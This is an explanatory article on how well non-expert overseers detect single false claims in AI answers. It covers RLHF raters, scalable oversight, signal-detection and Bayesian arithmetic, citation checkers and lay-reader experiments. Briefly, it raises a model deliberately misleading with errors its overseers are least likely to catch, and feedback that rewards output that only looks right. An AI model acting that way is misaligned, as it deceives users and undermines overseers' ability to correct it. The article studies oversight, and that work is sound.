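# Can non-expert overseers reliably spot a single false claim in AI output?

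## The checking task and how detection is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that can be mostly right and still contain a false statement. An overseer is a person who judges whether such an answer is acceptable, in order to train a model, evaluate it or use what it wrote. A non-expert is an overseer without specialist knowledge of the answer's subject, so a chemist is a non-expert on contract law. To study how often non-experts notice a single false claim, researchers mostly use texts whose errors the researchers already know.

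In a well-known case from February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer to the question of which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. Two of the three discoveries in the answer, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old, were real, according to Howell (2023) in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third credited Webb with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system" (Fortune, 2023), but the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before Webb's launch.

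The false claim closely resembles a true one. Webb does photograph planets outside the solar system, and HIP 65426 b was the first that Webb imaged directly. The false claim is also grammatical, specific and plausible for a space telescope. A reader has to know or look up who took the first picture of such a planet to reject it. Google put the answer in a blog post and a tweet and showed it at a livestreamed event before the mistake became news.

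### Who does the checking

Some overseers are paid raters whose judgements become training data. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

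*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model replaces most of the human rating to save money. A rater's choice therefore affects the scores of many answers that no person reads. If raters miss the false claim about the first exoplanet picture and prefer the answer that contains it, the training rewards answers of that kind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the general risk that unreliable feedback can reward output that only looks good, including misleading information. It also points out that evaluation and monitoring need accurate ratings. Without a reliable way to identify errors, a developer can't measure how often a model is wrong.

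In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term real-time oversight for a person correcting a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. They distinguish this from developers watching a system's behaviour over many cases and compliance officers enforcing rules. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems once the Act's rules for them apply. Everyday users, such as a parent with a question about telescopes, have no such structure to support them.

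Checking AI output gets harder as models improve. Researchers have responded with work on scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) consider systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Their non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge.

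Most of the proposed methods still end with a judge who has to recognise an error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one family of proposals in which people check the easier parts of a hard task and the protocol combines their verdicts into a verdict on the whole. A false claim that a checker misses in one part can then affect the overall result. These methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

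### Truth, authorship and lying

Spotting a false claim requires different evidence from working out whether a machine wrote a text or whether somebody is lying, although the tasks look similar. Anyone who saw Google's advertisement knew that a machine had written the answer, but this did not help them tell the exoplanet claim from the two correct ones. Being able to recognise machine-written prose every time would not have helped either.

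Scores from lie-detection experiments cannot stand in for scores on factual checking, because whether people are lying depends on what they believe, not on whether their statement is true. Someone who is good at reading hesitation or motive may therefore be a poor judge of facts about telescopes. Psychologists treat lie detection as a separate problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists it with medical diagnosis and industrial inspection as one of many tasks in which people must tell two kinds of thing apart.

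Intent does matter in one way, because a model that misleads people on purpose might produce exactly the errors its overseers are least likely to catch. Bowman and colleagues also have such future models in mind. Even then, the overseer would still be judging whether the statement is true.

### Test formats and what guessing scores

In the most direct test, readers rate each statement as true or false. Jain and colleagues gave this task to participants recruited through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. The participants judged single sentences from a set of 1,918 taken from answers by Google's Gemini model, and could search the web. The researchers used sentences rather than whole answers because trustworthy reference verdicts were easier to collect for single sentences. They counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as judging a sentence inaccurate, and counted "can't confidently assess"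 as a wrong response.

In this format, a guesser's score depends on the share of statements they flag, unless exactly half the statements are false. Someone who flags 30% of statements at random will flag about 30% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. If half the statements are false, that person will be right half the time, and so will any other guesser.

In a coarser test, readers judge only whether a text contains an error. When half the texts are flawed, guessing is again right half the time. The weakness of this format is that readers can get credit for rejecting a flawed text for a bad reason. Someone who objected to the claim about green pea galaxies in the Bard answer, but accepted the false one about exoplanets, would get full credit for calling the answer flawed.

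In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built a collection of expert-annotated solutions to difficult problems in medicine, coding and other fields. They score whether a judge reaches the right verdict separately from whether the judge identifies the error. The collection includes 294 arguments about computer programs that reach the right verdict on the program without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. They observe that research on scalable oversight has mostly measured only the verdict, and that a judge who is right for the wrong reasons may fail on harder problems.

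Locating the error is a stricter test than judging whether a text contains one. If a text has ten statements and the reader knows that exactly one is false, a random pick succeeds 10% of the time. If half the texts have no errors and the reader must first decide whether a text is flawed, someone who randomly calls half of them flawed and then picks a statement at random will locate the error in 5% of the flawed texts. When readers must explain in their own words what is wrong, guessing almost never succeeds.

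In a forced-choice test, the reader sees several items and must pick the odd one out, such as the false version of a sentence shown beside the true version. With m items, a guess has a 1/m chance of being right, or 50% for a pair. Readers only compare the items with one another, so their general level of suspicion doesn't affect the result. That is convenient for researchers, but the format also gives readers help that overseers seldom get. A reader who sees "Webb took the first picture" next to "the Very Large Telescope took the first picture" knows that one of the two is false and exactly which fact to check.

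The comparisons in RLHF look like forced choice, but there is no guarantee that exactly one answer contains an error. The rater picks the better answer, which may not be the more accurate one.

### Why percent correct misleads

Scoring readers by the percentage of statements they judge correctly can rank someone who flags nothing above someone who often catches the error. Suppose an answer has ten statements, one of them false. A reader who flags nothing scores 90%. A reader who catches the false statement 60% of the time and wrongly flags each true one 20% of the time averages 78%.

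Real test material has the same property. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models on 1,245 correct and 568 flawed sentences about surgery, so marking every sentence "correct" would score 69%. A more elaborate measure does not necessarily help. They report an F1 score with correct sentences as the target class, which combines the share of "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct sentences that are marked "correct". Marking everything "correct" would score 0.81 out of 1.

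The remedy is to report two rates separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of false statements that the reader flags as false. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true statements that the reader wrongly flags. Neither depends directly on how many false statements the test contains, although readers may flag statements more or less readily when errors are rare.

### Sensitivity and criterion

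H and F each depend on both how well a reader can tell false statements from true ones and how readily the reader objects. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that every statement provokes some amount of doubt in the reader. False statements provoke more doubt on average, but some true statements provoke more than some false ones. The reader flags a statement when the doubt passes a threshold.

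Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the average doubt for false statements and the average for true ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both come from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader is guessing. A positive c means the reader needs considerable doubt before objecting, and a negative c means a little doubt is enough.

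For the reader with H = 0.60 and F = 0.20, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.84, which gives d′ of about 1.1 and c of about 0.3. This reader has some ability to tell false statements from true ones, and leans towards letting statements pass.

A notice above the answer warning that it may contain mistakes could make the reader quicker to object. If H rises to 0.80 and F to 0.40, the reader catches a third more of the false statements but wrongly flags twice as many true ones. The reader is no better at telling them apart, because d′ is still 1.1 and only c has moved, from 0.3 to −0.3. If F had stayed at 0.20, d′ would have risen to 1.7, and the reader would have become better at the task.

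| Reader | H | F | d′ | c | Percent correct when one statement in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | no finite value | 90% |
| Before the warning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 78% |
| After the warning, only c moves | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 62% |
| Sensitivity improves | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0 | 80% |

Stanislaw and Todorov cite work in which instructions on the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. AI overseers can shift in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models audit recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how they had been checked. With more detail, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. Hit rates alone would not have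 shown this change, because the models' detection of planted errors stayed near 100%.

The formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve for both true and false statements, with the same spread. If it doesn't, d′ shifts when the criterion does. Equal spread is questionable for non-experts, who may happen to know the fact that contradicts one falsehood and know nothing about the next. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with simple true-or-false verdicts.

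When each text contains one error, a reader's hit rate on a single text can only be 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both values. Researchers therefore pool results over many texts or readers, or apply a small correction. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of false and true statements.

### What "reliably" could mean

Calls for reliable oversight rarely include a numerical standard. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that "reliably reduces the risks" of using a system, which leaves open how much reduction is enough. A usable standard needs both a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, because anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by flagging everything.

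Catching 90% of false statements while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of true ones requires a d′ of about 2.9. The reader from the worked example, whose d′ is 1.1, cannot meet that standard just by flagging more or fewer statements. If they keep false alarms to 5%, they will catch only about 29% of false statements, and to catch 90% they would have to flag more than half of the true ones.

The right balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on the harm each can do. A missed error in medical advice can injure someone, while a false alarm may take a minute to resolve with a search engine. In training, a false alarm penalises a model for a true statement. Long answers need a stricter limit on false alarms, because at a rate of 20% a checker wrongly flags, on average, nearly two statements in an answer with nine true ones.

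## What probability theory says about finding one false claim among many

Suppose the reader from the earlier example, with a hit rate H of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.20, checks an answer with 20 statements, one of them false. On average, this reader flags 0.6 false statements and 19 × 0.20 = 3.8 true ones, for a total of 4.4 flags. The reader's precision, the proportion of flagged statements that are false, is 0.6 / 4.4, or about 14%.

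### What a flag is worth

Precision depends on H and F, and also on the base rate b, the share of statements that are false to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three:

precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

With b = 1/20, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or 0.136. The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged statement is false = [b / (1 − b)] × (H / F)

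For this reader, H/F is 3, so a flag triples the odds that the claim is false, from 1:19 to 3:19. That is a probability of 3 in 22.

Many answers contain no false claim. If only one answer in ten does, one statement in every 200 is false, and a flag raises the odds that a statement is false from 1:199 to 3:199. About 1.5% of flags are then right, although the reader is as good at judging statements as before. For half the flags to be right, H/F would have to be 19 if every answer contains a false statement, and 199 if only one in ten does. A reader who still caught 60% of false statements would have to wrongly flag no more than about 3% of true ones in the first case, or 0.3% in the second.

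Readers can make their flags more reliable by objecting less often. With the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.1), a reader who cuts false alarms to 1% will be right on a little over a third of flags in the 20-statement answer, but will catch only 11% of the false statements.

Low precision is less of a problem for a reader who can look things up. Checking only the flagged statements takes 4.4 searches per answer instead of 20, and finds the false claim 60% of the time if the searches are reliable. The same number of searches on randomly chosen statements would find it 22% of the time.

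### Judging the answer as a whole

Things go worse if the reader rejects any answer that contains a flagged statement. The chance of at least one false flag among n true statements is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Suppose a reader flags 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones, judges each statement independently, and rejects any answer with at least one flag. If an answer contains one false claim and 19 true statements, the chance that the reader flags at least one of the true statements is 1 − 0.8¹⁹, or 98.6%. The reader also rejects 98.8% of answers with 20 true statements and no errors, so a rejection says almost nothing about whether an answer contains a false claim. If 10% of answers contain one, 10.05% of the rejected answers do. About one answer in ninety gets no flags, and 5% of those contain a false claim.

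The 98.6% figure assumes that flagging one statement doesn't change the reader's chance of flagging another. In practice, a reader who distrusts an answer may flag several statements, and a trusting reader may flag none. Such clustering would leave more answers without a false flag. It would not change the average of 3.8, because that is the sum of each statement's chance of being falsely flagged, whether or not the flags are independent.

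To keep 95% of these answers free of false flags, this reader would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.27% per statement. To also catch 60% of the false statements, they would need a d′ of about 3.0, nearly three times their actual value.

### Picking the one false statement

Now suppose the reader learns that exactly one of the 20 statements is false and has to name it. The best strategy is to pick the statement that provokes the most doubt. This succeeds when the false statement provokes more doubt than all 19 true ones. Under the bell-curve model of doubt described earlier, the chance of success among m statements is

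P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

Here x is a level of doubt, and φ(x − d′) is the probability density of the false statement provoking that much doubt. Φ(x) is the chance that a given true statement provokes less, so Φ(x)^(m − 1) is the chance that every true statement does. The integral adds up the product of these two terms over all levels of doubt.

For m = 20 and a d′ of 1.1, the reader picks the false statement about 25.5% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With two statements, the same reader would be right 78% of the time. A good score on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how often someone would find the same error in a long answer.

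A reader who picks at random from the statements they flagged finds the false one about 15% of the time. A flag doesn't record whether the reader's doubt was mild or strong. Researchers and developers could keep that information by asking readers to rate or rank their doubts.

### Citation checkers when errors are rare

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured how the same arithmetic affects software that checks references in scientific papers. Language models sometimes invent references or get their details wrong, and some of these errors have reached published papers. The benchmark has 2,526 bibliographic entries, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error, such as a non-existent venue or authors taken from another paper. The software judges only the bibliographic details, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

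The test covered thirteen general checkers, twelve of them language models without search tools. They wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, caught 92% of the false references, the highest share of the thirteen, and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. About 54% of the references in the test were false, so roughly 87% of its flags were right.

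Real submissions contain far fewer bad references. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share, and at that rate only about 10% of Sonnet's flags would be correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the best precision of the thirteen models, at about 16%, because it wrongly flagged only 5% of real references, but it missed more than half of the false ones. For the models that flagged the most references, fewer than one flag in 35 would be correct.

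The ranking of checkers by precision depends on H/F, so it hardly changes as the base rate moves between 1% and 5%. A person has to review each flag, and the base rate determines how much work this creates. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a checker is usable depends mostly on its false-alarm rate.

They got better results with a two-stage system. A rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model that can search databases. With Sonnet as the second stage, the system caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. By Bayes' rule, about 35% of its flags would be correct if 2% of references were false. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark. Most of the false references were also synthetic.

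### Adding more readers

Another way to improve on one reader is to combine the flags of three. If the three judge independently, acting on any single flag catches the false statement with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, but it also wrongly flags each true statement with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

If three readers each flag a claim independently with probability p, the chance that at least two flag it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. When each reader flags 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, a majority vote flags 64.8% of false claims and 10.4% of true ones. The vote catches slightly more errors than one reader does and roughly halves the false alarms.

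| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False flags per 20-statement answer | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60% | 20% | 3.8 | 14% |
| Any of three | 93.6% | 48.8% | 9.3 | 9% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 10.4% | 2.0 | 25% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.8% | 0.2 | 59% |
| At least two of three, with shared blind spots | 59.4% | 15.2% | 2.9 | 17% |

The last row drops the assumption of independence, which is hard to defend when the readers are non-experts. People who lack the same specialist knowledge tend to miss the same errors and may find the same true statements odd. Suppose half the false statements are easy and half are hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader still catches 60% on average. A majority of three catches 97.2% of the easy errors but only 21.6% of the hard ones, or 59.4% overall, which is slightly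 worse than one reader alone.

False alarms can overlap in the same way. In the table's last row, a fifth of the true statements sound wrong, and each reader flags those 60% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Each reader still wrongly flags 20% of true statements on average, but the majority now wrongly flags 15.2% instead of 10.4%.

Adding still more readers makes this worse. A very large panel voting by majority would catch every easy error and miss every hard one, for a hit rate of 50%. It would also flag every true statement that sounds wrong, for a false-alarm rate of 20%. A single reader from the panel would do better alone. An equally large panel of fully independent readers would make almost no mistakes.

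The citation checkers show both kinds of overlap. Almost all the models were weakest on the same two errors: swapped author lists and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. In a test of recent publications, eight of the twelve models also wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of real papers, often because the papers were unfamiliar. Polling several such models would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

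Kim and colleagues also found that acting on any single warning can cause many false alarms. When models could search several databases, they tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though each database covers only part of the literature. In the May 2026 runs, searching raised Sonnet's false-alarm rate from about 13% to 43%. (The 16% given earlier, also without searches, comes from a September rerun.) The researchers recommend flagging a reference only when all the databases lack it or its details conflict, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

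### How often current models are wrong

The worked example assumes that 5% of statements are false. Published rates for real models vary widely with the questions asked and what counts as an error.

The lowest figure comes from Aigazine, a website that summarised an OpenAI system card, the safety and performance document released with a model. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. In the same comparison, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong. Its rate was 4.5% in an earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, so changing the test can apparently shift the error rate more than changing the model version.

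Models tend to make more errors on more specialised material. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for code and measured the share of software packages they mentioned that did not exist. This ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, no better than the best model in a similar test from 2024. Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of a deliberately hard set of multilingual questions incorrectly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results.

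AI answers to legal questions come closest to the case of one false claim among many. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. When one system built on GPT-4 answered questions about the EU's data-protection law, 30.8% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim, but only 2.9% of its claims were unsupported. Across the systems, answers with isolated errors were more common than answers full of errors. Most of the faulty claims lacked support in the retrieved texts rather than contradicting them, so some may have been true.

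The table repeats the example with these rates. It counts unsupported claims as false and keeps the reader's H at 0.60 and F at 0.20.

| Model and material | Share of claims that are false | False claims per 20 statements | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, everyday prompts | 0.8% | 0.16 | 2% |
| GPT-4 system, data-protection law | 2.9% | 0.58 | 8% |
| Five models, software packages | 3.6–5.0% | 0.7–1.0 | 10–14% |
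| GPT-5 Thinking, ChatGPT traffic | 4.5% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, hard questions | 12.1% | 2.4 | 29% |

At the 0.8% rate, 100 answers contain 16 false statements and 1,984 true ones. The reader catches 9.6 of the false statements and wrongly flags about 397 true ones, or 41 for every false statement caught. If each flag took a minute to check, finding one false statement would take about 42 minutes.

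Newer models have probably lowered precision further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that factual error rates fell by roughly 60% between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another substantial drop in factual errors, on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. OpenAI warns that neither test shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. But when errors are already rare, precision falls almost in proportion to the error rate. If the error rate fell by 60% from 0.8%, only about 1% of the reader's flags would be correct.

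The user would still be better off. At 0.8%, the reader misses about 6 false statements per 100 answers, compared with 36 at 4.5%. With better models, people miss fewer errors, but each remaining error takes more checking to find. This assumes the reader keeps checking as carefully, which people may not do when errors are rare.

Astra's widely reported "hallucination rate" does not belong in this comparison because it probably measures how often the model makes inaccurate statements about its own capabilities, not how often its factual claims are wrong. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of such statements on which Astra did three times better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches the published scores of 4.2% and 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the rate in the launch post went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.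 Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation".

### Auditing a model whose errors are rare

An auditor can estimate how often a model is wrong from a random sample of its statements, without finding every false claim, as long as the verdicts on the sample are trustworthy. The sample has to be larger when errors are rare. If a fraction b of the statements are false, the auditor needs to check about 3/b statements to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That is 60 statements when 5% are false and about 375 when 0.8% are.

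Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related result about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between the two. Wang shows that with m randomly drawn, correctly labelled answers, the best achievable error in estimating that gap is on the order of

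(Lε / m)^(1/3)

To estimate calibration error to within δ, the auditor needs on the order of Lε/δ³ labelled answers. Here ε is the model's error rate, and L is the maximum rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes.

For a fixed δ, that number falls as errors become rarer. It rises only if the auditor wants δ to shrink with ε, which is reasonable because an uncertainty of five percentage points is useless when the model errs 1% of the time. If L is 1 and δ is half the error rate, the formula gives 800 labels at an error rate of 10% and 80,000 at 1%.

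The proof assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence and that many of the model's confidence scores lie near its average accuracy. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a logarithmic factor. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to sample needs far fewer labels, about ε/δ². In the same example, that is 40 labels at a 10% error rate and 400 at 1%.

None of this limits how well a person can spot a false claim in a particular answer, because the theorem concerns an average over many answers and takes the labels as correct. Wang also proves that no method without true labels can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error. Yet in his tests on a large multiple-choice exam, answers with higher confidence scores were more often right. Those scores could therefore help a reader decide which statements to check first, even where they cannot show how well calibrated the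 model is.

The need for correct labels is a serious obstacle when non-experts supply them. If 0.8% of statements are false, the reader in the example flags 20.3% of all statements, compared with 20% if none are false. An auditor who knows H and F exactly can recover the true rate:

b = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

But the estimate is very sensitive to F, the reader's false-alarm rate. If F is actually 21% and the auditor believes it is 20%, the estimate is 3.3%, four times the true rate.

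## Experiments on how well lay readers flag false statements

The reader in the worked examples, who flags 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones, is hypothetical. Researchers have measured how members of the public judge AI answers without a search engine or an AI assistant. In the most detailed of these experiments, both rates were lower. People failed to flag most subtle errors, but they flagged few true answers.

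### Everyday questions with planted errors

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, write three answers to each question. The first was true, and the researchers checked it by hand. They asked the model to include subtle fabrications in the second and substantial ones in the third.

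The paper calls the false versions minor and major hallucinations, although the errors were planted and "hallucination" usually refers to a falsehood that a model produces unprompted. In an answer about Napoleon's height, the true version gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor version 5 feet 4 inches and the major version 7 feet 2 inches. Even a minor hallucination could contain more than one false detail, since this one also called Napoleon notably shorter than the men of his era and traced his nickname, "Little Corporal", to his size.

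The 419 participants were US residents on Prolific, and 59% of them were students or had a degree. Each read 18 answers, 12 of which were false. The answers were two or three sentences long, and participants rated each one from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning "unsure". They took about 13 minutes, or roughly 43 seconds per answer. About half of them saw a warning next to every answer.

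The 207 participants who saw no warning gave true answers an average rating of 3.98, minor hallucinations 3.29 and major ones 2.56. They ranked the three kinds correctly, but their average rating for minor hallucinations was still on the "accurate" side of the scale. In the table, a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging the answer. The false-alarm rates are 100% minus the other two shares.

| Answer | Warning shown | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | Rated accurate |
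|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Minor errors | No | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Major errors | No | 48% | 24% | 27% |
| True | Yes | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Minor errors | Yes | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Major errors | Yes | 57% | 20% | 23% |

Readers who saw no warning did clearly better than guessing. Pooled over all readers, their hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.7 for minor errors and 1.3 for major ones. Nahar and colleagues describe the hit rates as near or below chance, because someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 on 40% of answers. But that person would also flag 40% of the true answers, and these readers flagged only 9%.

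Readers struggled partly because of truth bias, the tendency to take a statement as true unless something prompts doubt. They also had doubts about many errors that they did not reject. Counting "unsure" as a flag raises the hit rate to 50% for minor errors and 73% for major ones, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 28%.

Participants could also like or dislike each answer, with feedback buttons modelled on ChatGPT's. Without a warning, they liked 55% of the answers with minor errors and disliked 25%, so training a model on these ratings would, on balance, reward minor errors. Answers with major errors received slightly more dislikes than likes.

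### Answers from newer models

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same group's GPT-3.5 task with answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Of the 560 participants, 191 had no search results to consult. Each of these 191 rated three true answers, three with minor hallucinations and three with major ones. Their ratings averaged 3.98 for true answers, 3.66 for minor hallucinations and 3.01 for major ones.

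The gap between true answers and those with minor errors shrank from 0.69 points to 0.32, and the gap for major errors shrank from 1.42 to 0.97. Better writing by the newer models could explain this, although in 2024 the group had expected GPT-4 to be little more convincing than GPT-3.5. The group had also changed the instructions for producing the false answers, which could have made the errors milder.

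Readers had some sense of where they were weak, as they were less confident in their ratings of minor hallucinations than of true answers or major hallucinations. Nahar and colleagues also measured how much each participant enjoys analytical thinking. Across the whole sample, including people with search results, those who enjoy it more gave major hallucinations lower ratings but did no better with minor ones. Willingness to think hard seems to help with blatant errors, but it can't supply a fact the reader doesn't know. Even so, the participants who enjoy analytical thinking more were more confident about every kind of answer.

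The most recent version, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used answers written in October 2025 by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then leading models. In February 2026, 599 US participants took part in the experiment. In the group whose AI never refused a question, 121 people each rated nine true and nine false answers. True answers again averaged 3.98, and false ones 3.06.

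This study did not divide errors into minor and major. Its gap of 0.92 points is between the average gaps for false answers in the 2024 study (about 1.05) and the 2025 study (about 0.65). The three experiments therefore show no steady trend as models improve. They also provide little evidence about the errors that current models make by accident, because the researchers asked for the falsehoods each time.

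In the other four groups, the AI sometimes declined to answer. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 1.9 points higher for definite answers than for refusals, but only 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones. Nahar and colleagues point out that this is a risk for RLHF, because raters may prefer an answer they suspect is wrong to "I don't know". A model trained on those choices would learn to guess instead of declining to answer.

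People who strongly dislike uncertainty were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false. Their ratings of the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerate uncertainty well.

### Invented news

Chen and Shu (2023) found a much lower hit rate in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write a piece of news. Lacking current information, the model made up events, names, dates and quotations. Evaluators from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 100 such items was "factual" or "nonfactual" from reading alone, and correctly labelled 9.6% of them as nonfactual.

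Only ten evaluators took part, and their individual scores ranged from 2% to 19%. With so few people, the true average could plausibly lie between about 6% and 13%. Chen and Shu describe only false items, so there is no false-alarm rate by which to judge whether the evaluators did better than guessing.

Comparisons within the study are more informative because the same ten people judged every kind of item. They spotted 40.7% of false news stories written by humans, but only 24.2% of those ChatGPT rewrote in a serious, calm style. The rewrites were supposed to keep the content the same, so the wording probably caused the drop.

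Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, showed 897 Canadian adults eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI tools, and asked whether each event had happened. Participants called 54% of the items fake. The reported odds ratio between false and genuine items implies that they flagged roughly 56% of the false ones and 52% of the genuine ones. The average d′ was 0.15, barely above the 0 expected from guessing. The score was low partly because the researchers used a pretest to avoid headlines that nearly everyone would judge alike.

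| Study | Readers | Material | Share of items false | False items flagged | True items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues (2024) | 207 | GPT-3.5 answers | 67% | 25% (minor), 48% (major) | 9% |
| Nahar and colleagues (2025) | 191 | Answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 | 67% | Average ratings only | Average ratings only |
| Nahar and colleagues (2026) | 121 | Answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | Average ratings only | Average ratings only |
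| Chen and Shu | 10 | News invented by ChatGPT | All, as described | 9.6% | Unknown |
| Tulin and colleagues | 897 | Headlines with pictures | 50% | About 56% | About 52% |

The readers of everyday answers tended to believe them, while the Canadians leaned slightly towards disbelief. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people recognised false news better than true news, the reverse of the pattern with everyday answers. How often people wrongly flag true news is therefore a poor guide to how they judge a chatbot's answer about health or physics.

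### Warnings, labels and training

The warning in the GPT-3.5 experiment was based on ChatGPT's 2023 disclaimer that answers might be inaccurate about people, places or facts. With the warning, the hit rate rose from 25% to 32% for minor errors and from 48% to 57% for major ones, while false alarms stayed at 8–9%. Sensitivity seems to have improved, with d′ rising from 0.7 to 0.9 for minor errors and from 1.3 to 1.6 for major ones, whereas the warning in the earlier worked example changed only the criterion. If "unsure" counts as a flag, d′ rises by only about 0.1 for each type of error.

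The paper's ethics statement says participants knew that a machine had written the texts and that some might be false, so the warning was probably more a reminder than new information. Nahar and colleagues suspect that it worked because their participants, who were fairly educated and comfortable with technology, knew enough to act on their doubts. The warning did not stop people from liking or sharing false answers, and even when it appeared beside every answer, readers failed to reject two thirds of the minor errors.

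Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested a label that disclosed only that AI had produced a text. They showed 433 people in China eight popular-science posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were correct, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese scientific association had debunked. Each participant rated the credibility of all eight, and a random selection of the posts had a red label stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

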